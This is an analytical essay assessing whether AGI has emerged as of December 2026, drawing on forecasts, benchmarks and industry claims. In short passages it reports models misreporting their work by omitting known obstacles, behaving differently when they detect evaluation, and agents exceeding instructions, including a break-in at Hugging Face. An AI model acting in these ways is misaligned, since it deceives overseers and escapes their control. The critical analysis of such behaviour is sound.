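An "embryonic" rating doesn't necessarily mean that a technology's future is uncertain. Gartner gave AI-ready data the same rating, and nobody doubted that organisations could check whether their data was fit for use. The rating is consistent with an uncertain future for AGI, but it adds little to the main reasons for expecting one, which are that well-funded groups are pursuing incompatible designs and researchers disagree about whether scaling will be enough.

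If nobody knows what AGI still requires, it could take fifty years or a few months of work on an idea that someone already has. Anyone who uses the rating to dismiss AGI is mistaking uncertainty about when it will arrive for evidence that it is far off.

### How well the Hype Cycle has predicted

Gartner's estimate would deserve some trust, regardless of den Hamer's reasons, if the firm's earlier estimates had usually been right. Gartner says its method offers "a view of how a technology or application will evolve over time", so it is fair to judge the charts as forecasts.

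Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the first Hype Cycle in 1995, after noticing that excitement about new technologies kept rising, collapsing and partly recovering. In 1999 one of her colleagues applied it to online business and predicted a crash, and the dotcom bubble burst soon afterwards. But predicting that disappointment will follow excitement is easier than predicting when a particular technology will reach each phase, or whether it will get there at all.

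Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 technologies through Gartner's reports on energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, then looked more closely at three: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. If Gartner's curve describes real expectations, public attention to a technology should rise and fall roughly in step with its position on the chart. They measured attention by counting news articles and internet searches. After comparing the results with Gartner's method, they wrote that they had to "strongly criticize" it, and they proposed a mathematical model that would let Gartner put numbers on its judgements.

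Three technologies are a small sample, and power stations take much longer to build than software. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's data for technologies that had gone through the full cycle and found results that didn't fit the model. They suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life cycle, which keeps the idea of hype without assuming that every technology follows Gartner's curve. Steinert also worked on the first paper, so this one is not fully independent confirmation.

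*Does Gartner's Hype Cycle Theory Match Practice?* (Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues, 2025) reviewed articles on the Hype Cycle and found that academics and people in industry saw it differently. The paper lists some benefits, along with limitations that include flaws in the method and in how Gartner gathers information, and the simplification of complicated events. It also calls for a mathematical version tested against evidence. Steinert and Leifer had proposed something similar fifteen years earlier.

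The venture capitalist Michael Mullany couldn't find a review of Gartner's past Hype Cycles, so he wrote one from an investor's point of view in December 2016. His review, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), opens by comparing what happened to three technologies on the 1995 chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became so common that people stopped noticing it. Emergent computing disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition seemed nearly ready but took decades longer to mature.

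Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said Gartner's predictions had held up "Not that well." Mullany counted more than 200 technologies over the two decades, more than 50 of which appeared in only one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved through the cycle more or less as expected. According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a short summary on a networking blog, he also found that major technologies had become mainstream without anyone noticing and others had made progress after attention moved elsewhere.

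This is one investor's reading with hindsight, and he didn't fix in advance what would count as a correct prediction. Disappearances from the chart are also hard to interpret. BigDATAwire reports that Gartner replaced two entries on its 2024 emerging-technologies chart, autonomous agents and multiagent systems, with a single entry for AI agents in 2025, placed just short of the Peak of Inflated Expectations. Someone counting names would record two disappearances and one new technology, although much of the work was the same.

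Generative AI's place on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart needs similarly careful interpretation. It was on the chart in 2020, but Gartner dropped it from the August 2022 edition, which BigDATAwire suggested was a mistake. ChatGPT appeared three months later, and in 2023 generative AI was back on the chart, at the Peak.

The removal was badly timed, but it wasn't a forecast that generative AI would fail. Gartner picks only a few dozen technologies for this chart and often drops some to make room for new ones. The 2022 edition included foundation models and software that writes code, so Gartner had kept the underlying technology and one of its main uses. Its analysts didn't foresee how soon and how quickly the public would adopt generative AI. They could make the same kind of mistake about AGI.

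Gartner's poor forecasting record is a reason to give its date for AGI little weight, but not a reason to think AGI is closer than Gartner predicts. Speech recognition took longer than expected and generative AI caught on sooner, so there is no obvious correction to apply. The record has less bearing on the word "embryonic", which describes the present. Anyone can check that rating by looking for a product that does what Gartner's definition requires.

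### What current forecasts are about

Other forecasters give dates for AGI, or for something near it. Their dates range from 2028 to 2116, partly because they are forecasting different events.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of the event closest to the usual meaning of AGI. The institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert put the chance of such agreement before 2100 at 80%. Assuming agreement by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

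The panel's 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, and half of that probability falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person, but it suggests that the typical expert thought AGI by 2050 was somewhat less likely than not. The panel's date also includes the time its members would need to recognise AGI, which could be long, given how much people disagree about what the term means.

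The medians hide a great deal of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, analysed the panel's forecasts on many questions and divided the total variation into two parts. In the standard formula,

total variance = average variance within each expert's forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

About half of the uncertainty came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from individual experts being very unsure themselves. So even if you knew which expert to believe, about half of the uncertainty would remain.

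Murphy and colleagues also report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence. Those leaders know more about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. The panel may be too conservative, since the institute itself says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

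One of the panel's forecasts may soon be tested. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI made a claim about one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. If mathematicians accept the claim, the event will have happened about fourteen years before the forecast's deadline. One such result wouldn't show that the panel's AGI dates are wrong by a similar amount, because mathematics is the kind of work where software can check the answer.

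Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", each with more than 1,800 forecasters. Both forecasts are for when a system will pass a fixed set of tests. For the first, a single system has to pass for human in a typed conversation, do well on Winograd questions and the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. For the second, a system has to pass a longer conversation test that includes images and sound, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a complicated model car.

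A system could do all this and still be worse than a good accountant or lawyer at their job. But the model car requires a robot, which makes it harder in one respect than anything in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. So the definitions probably don't explain the whole 18-year gap between the experts' date and the later Metaculus date. Metaculus forecasters choose to take part, and people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to do so.

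AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed far more AI researchers than either. In late 2023, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals answered its survey (Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so this date belongs with E in the formula above and can't be compared directly with Gartner's.

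The same survey gives good reason to treat all such dates with caution. Among respondents asked about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, which is 69 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The gap therefore appears to come mainly from the wording of the question. The dates also change between surveys. In the previous survey, a year earlier, the 50% date for every task was 2060.

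The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Later in 2026 the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

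The project's original model uses METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, and estimates how much more computing power and improvement in methods it would take to reach the milestone. Naam's objection that such benchmark tasks are cleaner than real work therefore applies to the model. Even if the predicted date is right, a company could have an Automated Coder and still need people to decide which research is worth doing.

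Kokotajlo and Lifland also worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they traded some plausibility for detail, though the title looks like a forecast. A story with many specific events is less likely to come true than a vague one, even if its general direction is right. The scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

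| Forecaster | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI company would give up its human programmers before its AI | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes four tests ("weakly general AI") | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | One system passes a harder set, including a robotic task | October 2032 |
| Gartner, 2025 | About 20% of the target audience has adopted AGI or is adopting it | After 2035 |
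| Superforecasters, June 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Expert panel, June 2026 | Same event as the superforecasters' | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

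Gartner's date is in the middle of the table, but it doesn't really conflict with the dates on either side, because it is for mainstream adoption of AGI rather than its arrival. If adoption takes four years, AGI that arrives in October 2032, as Metaculus users expect of their harder test, would become mainstream in late 2036, more than ten years after Gartner's 2025 chart. Arrival in 2050 would put adoption in 2054, which also fits Gartner's estimate. With that lag, the estimate would be wrong only if someone built AGI by about 2031.

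## Signs that the field is moving on

Nobody can check Gartner's ten-year estimate until the mid-2030s, but AGI's maturity rating could rise from embryonic to the next level, emerging, at any time. That would happen when vendors started selling AGI and industry leaders started piloting it.

A technology can move from embryonic to emerging with few users. In 2024 Gartner rated autonomic systems as emerging although less than 1% of their target audience used them, the same usage band as AGI. But the telecoms company Ericsson had already demonstrated an autonomic system that tuned a 5G network as it learned, and Gartner's analysts advised clients to pilot the technology. For quantum AI, which was rated embryonic, they recommended sponsoring university research and tracking progress.

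Selling a product as AGI is weak evidence by itself, because a vendor could simply relabel an existing model. Better evidence would show that the system can handle unfamiliar tasks and reliably complete long ones without human intervention. People outside the company would also have to agree on a test for AGI and accept that the product passes it. Gartner's scale has no thresholds for these criteria, so choosing them is a matter of judgement.

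### Unfamiliar tasks

The ARC Prize Foundation's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. The foundation tested them on about 500 members of the public who weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it.

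ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports top scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, a difference that comes from the harness. In the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long conversations.

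| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best Standard score by 34 points. This suggests that many of its failures in the Standard harness came from losing track of what it had worked out, and fewer from being unable to work it out. OpenAI had made a similar argument in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI's harness kept its reasoning.

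People remember their own reasoning between moves, so the adapter seems a fair test of the product a customer would use. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too, and only that harness allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how easily the two get mixed up. Many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

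Astra also learned the games quickly. With the adapter and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline leaves out people who never finished a level, so it is harder to beat than the typical participant. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could complete the games, and calls the result a "material milestone".

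It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, though. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Little in an office or a laboratory works like that. Developers can also train a model on tasks that resemble a published test, even if the test items stay secret.

A convincing threshold would therefore be a general-purpose model matching untrained people on a new kind of test, released after the model is finished and run in the same harness for every developer. The model should do this on two very different tests, to rule out luck with one format. Astra hasn't met this threshold, because it scored 62.7% in the common harness and the games had been public since at least July.

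### Long tasks, done reliably

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR first pays skilled people to do most of its test tasks and takes an average of their successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours, the figure Naam gives for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. On the same curve, its 99% horizon would be about ten minutes, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to work that has to be right nearly every time. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many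 more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success still varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to The Information's account, relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that AI can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure probably assumes a 50% success rate, since that is the level METR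 usually emphasises.

In May, METR had warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours because its tasks were too easy. The update added much longer ones. The warning seems justified, given the figures in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, that 13-fold range equals about 15 months of progress.

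The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This weakens inferences from how quickly AI progressed through that range. It is less of a problem for recent models, because outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily with the logarithm of human time.

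Witkin raises a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR concedes much of the first point. Its tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can mark them. The people it timed had no prior knowledge of the project, so an experienced employee might do the same work much faster. However, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the results mostly stayed within the earlier margins of error, so the horizons don't depend heavily on a few tasks.

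In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found that horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use differ in length but show similar exponential growth. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The November update also included work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

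A reasonable threshold for AGI would be 80% success on week-long tasks in several unrelated fields, including some where experts have to judge the result. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from four hours to 40 in about a year. That would meet the threshold for software, but models might still fall short in law, teaching or management.

### Work without human rescue

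Companies' own records are a useful check on benchmarks, because employees give agents vague instructions and broken tools. Naam used data from inside Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. He got about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long.

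Getting from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week would take a little over seven doublings. That would take about 26 months at one doubling every 3.6 months, and longer on the slower trend that Naam found in real work.

OpenAI estimates that agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October. If an agent had one such task on each of five working days, and the outcomes were independent, it would finish all five without help about 0.5% of the time. Real outcomes aren't independent, since an agent that understands a project on Monday probably has an advantage on Tuesday. But the figure helps explain why a model can have a week-long horizon on METR's tasks and still need a lot of supervision at work.

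Repeated tests are another way to measure reliability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of spreadsheet questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on a single attempt. A company that used only the single-attempt figure would underestimate how often the answer changed.

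Counts of rescues can mislead because staff choose which tasks to delegate, and someone may repair the work after the agent has finished. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software runs a set of tests on it. The agent's own account can also mislead. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both of its new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A supervisor who relied on those reports would record too few failures.

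A good threshold would be for agents to complete, without help, at least 80% of a random sample of real day-long tasks from several occupations. Outsiders would count every correction to the agents' work, including those made later. Skilled employees also ask for help, so the same outsiders should count how often they need it on similar tasks. If employees finish only 70% alone, 80% is too strict.

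### An agreed test, and someone to apply it

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contractual reason to define AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter was too vague to determine when that had happened, so the two companies privately agreed on a definition based on about $100 billion in profits.

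In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration it made that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it hadn't changed.

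Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement again on 27 April. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". OpenAI's announcement (2026) doesn't mention AGI or the panel, and none of the terms it describes depends on the panel's decision. Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, which seems right, although the full contract isn't public and may still provide for the panel.

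The arrangement had obvious weaknesses, since the panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, and the public never saw the panel's criteria. But Microsoft had money at stake and a strong reason to challenge a premature claim. Since April, OpenAI has been able to say it has built AGI without giving Microsoft a reason to object.

Developers have made some progress on shared measurements since then. In November OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed that other developers do the same. Perplexity comes from the training loss:

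perplexity = e^L

L is the average loss per token, so lower perplexity means the model predicts text better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, another article by Mowshowitz, supports publication but points out that perplexity reflects only pretraining and that scores from different companies are hard to compare. For example, if one company's software divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token is higher.

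OpenAI's data illustrate the first problem. Mowshowitz notes that perplexity hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later training improved the models' abilities enormously. Perplexity then fell sharply from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. Perplexity may help measure pace, but it can't serve as a test for AGI.

Independent evaluators also depend on the companies for access. In a November study of Anthropic that took 11 weeks, four METR researchers concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Outsiders can't check that figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. But groups like METR are still far less independent than bank examiners, because their access depends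 on company policy.

Real agreement would require at least two competing developers to accept the same definition, tests and pass mark in advance, and an outside body to run the tests and be free to publish the result without a developer's permission. Competitors might still agree on an easy test because they all benefit from passing it, so the outside body should also help choose the test.

### Sale and acceptance

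OpenAI has come close to claiming that it sells AGI. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." Customers could soon use Astra in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API.

Acceptance has been much patchier. ARC Prize, whose test gave Astra one of its best results, declined to call Astra AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same score on its general index as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra ranked below Sol on the firm's test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, and did worse in some tests of customer service, scientific programming and long documents. Most people wouldn't expect a general intelligence to be better at new puzzles but worse at some ordinary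 jobs.

Enthusiastic users don't necessarily accept the AGI label. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a review by early testers, describes the model as a fully capable "AI Engineer" that costs less than $6 an hour. It can choose and train models, deploy whole systems and direct other agents. But the reviewers said they weren't qualified to judge the claim that AGI had arrived.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in its service for professional work, with examples such as building a valuation spreadsheet or drafting an investment memo. Mowshowitz judged in *AI #197* that the model had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Companies are buying and trying such systems, but they are testing whether the systems help with particular jobs, which they can do without deciding whether the product is AGI.

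A pilot should count as a pilot of AGI only if the buyer gives one system unrelated jobs, without a separate engineering project for each, and expects it to learn them roughly as a capable new employee would. At least two independent evaluators should also agree that the system meets a definition of AGI published before the sale. Sales figures would be a poor substitute for these tests, because a cheap and excellent coding agent could outsell a true AGI.

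### Stalls and false progress

In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics problems) and ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). Once the best models score nearly 100%, a test can't show whether the next one is better. Tests with room left are more informative, such as AutomationBench, which covers business tasks that involve several steps and applications. Live Science lists Astra's score on it as 41.4%.

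In a real stall, the best scores would stop rising on several unsaturated tests, over several generations of models, while spending kept growing. Astra's flat result on the Artificial Analysis index is a small piece of evidence of a stall, especially because its cost per task on general tests was about 75% higher than its predecessor's. But Astra's score in the Standard harness rose eightfold in the same generation, so it would be odd to call 2026 a year of stagnation.

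Small choices by a developer can also inflate a result. Fortune reported that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the published version gave it as 99.9%. These figures match the Provider Adapter results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have chosen the better setting. OpenAI also briefly changed Astra's published hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score.

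Some results come entirely from the developer. OpenAI surveyed about 4,000 people for a new benchmark of everyday tasks, and a group of about 100 wrote the tasks and marking schemes. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* reports that Astra scored 80%, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2. The survey is a sensible way to find out what customers want, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the score, and developers often use their own evaluations to improve their models. The gain may be real and still not carry over to tasks outside the benchmark.

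Even an independent test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this detection in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators can compare test results with records of ordinary use, but only if the developer gives them access to those records.

A loosened definition is easier to catch, because anyone can compare a company's claim to have built AGI with the definition it used before. For instance, Astra's launch results don't show that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter. Renaming an existing product would be just as easy to spot, because its scores and its need for supervision would stay the same.

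### The case that recent feats are overstated

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, two long-standing critics of the AI industry, think the public has been watching a marketing campaign. In a September article for MIT Technology Review, published in Japanese as *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな* (2026), they argue that the summer's hacking incidents mainly revealed poor security and that the companies' mathematical results were less novel than they appeared. In their view, developers describe software as if it were a person to suggest that it is an early form of AGI. They add that talk of a "rogue model" shifts responsibility from the company to its product.

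They are right about responsibility. An AI agent can't attack another company unless someone builds it, runs it and fails to contain it. OpenAI says it greatly reduced Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions, which implies that this behaviour results at least partly from how a company trains its models.

The argument about security is less convincing as an argument about ability. Poor defences may have made the break-in at Hugging Face easier, but the agents still had to find a way in. Either way, the break-in is weak evidence of general intelligence, because finding flaws in software is one of the easiest tasks to train a model to do.

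AI's work in mathematics has become harder to dismiss since the article appeared. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open question about prime numbers. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

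If the proof is correct, its central result can't have come from an existing paper, because nobody had proved the hypothesis before. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean matches the original hypothesis and that the proof doesn't rely on an extra assumption. They can do this without trusting Anthropic or reading every line. But they can't tell from this check how much of the thinking Alpoge did, and Gebru and Bender could reasonably say that his part deserves as much attention as Claude's.

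Critics of hype also have evidence for their broader complaint. The press spread a misleading comparison of ARC-AGI-3 scores, OpenAI's published figures changed, and Anthropic withheld much of the evidence about its research. The critics have good reason to doubt that Astra is AGI, but marketing alone doesn't explain the large improvement ARC Prize found when it ran Astra on hidden games, even in the less favourable harness.

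The best results are concentrated in work that software can check, which makes much of this argument harder to settle. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that its finding of faster progress may not apply to other tasks. METR's results for evaluation design and philosophical arguments suggest the warning is justified.

### A scorecard for December 2026

The scorecard applies the same thresholds to two definitions of AGI. Gartner's demanding definition covers both physical and virtual environments. DeepMind's Competent AGI is more lenient and requires performance at the level of the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks.

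| Threshold | Gartner's AGI | Competent AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Matches untrained people on two new kinds of test, in a common harness | Not met: ARC-AGI-3 has no physical tasks | Partly: 62.7% on one narrow format |
| 80% success on week-long tasks in several fields | Not met | Partly: about a week on METR's tasks, probably at 50% success |
| Finishes 80% of a random sample of day-long tasks without rescue | Not met | Not met: about 35% at OpenAI, on tasks its staff chose |
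| Rival developers accept one test, and an outside body runs it | Not met | Not met: DeepMind's levels still lack a standard test |
| Buyers pilot it in unrelated jobs, and independent evaluators accept it as AGI | Not met | Partly: sales and pilots, but no such acceptance |

AGI should count as emerging only when it meets every threshold in a column, and by that rule it is still embryonic under both definitions. Turning these verdicts into points and adding them up would be a mistake, because strong sales can't make up for an agent that needs constant help, and GPT-5's mathematical ability can't make up for its lack of memory.

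Dropping the requirement for an agreed test wouldn't change either verdict, and neither would lowering the bar for unaided work to 50%, although OpenAI's agents are close to that on tasks of two to four hours. Both requirements are arguably stricter than what Gartner asks of other technologies. Companies sold cars long before anyone agreed on a standard test for them, and Gartner expects first-generation products to need a lot of customisation.

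Under the lenient definition, the result for unfamiliar tasks could change soonest. ARC Prize is already exploring tests of open-ended innovation, and a model that did well on one at its first attempt would be much stronger evidence than another perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Under Gartner's definition, even full marks on all the current measures couldn't show success, because none of them includes a physical task.
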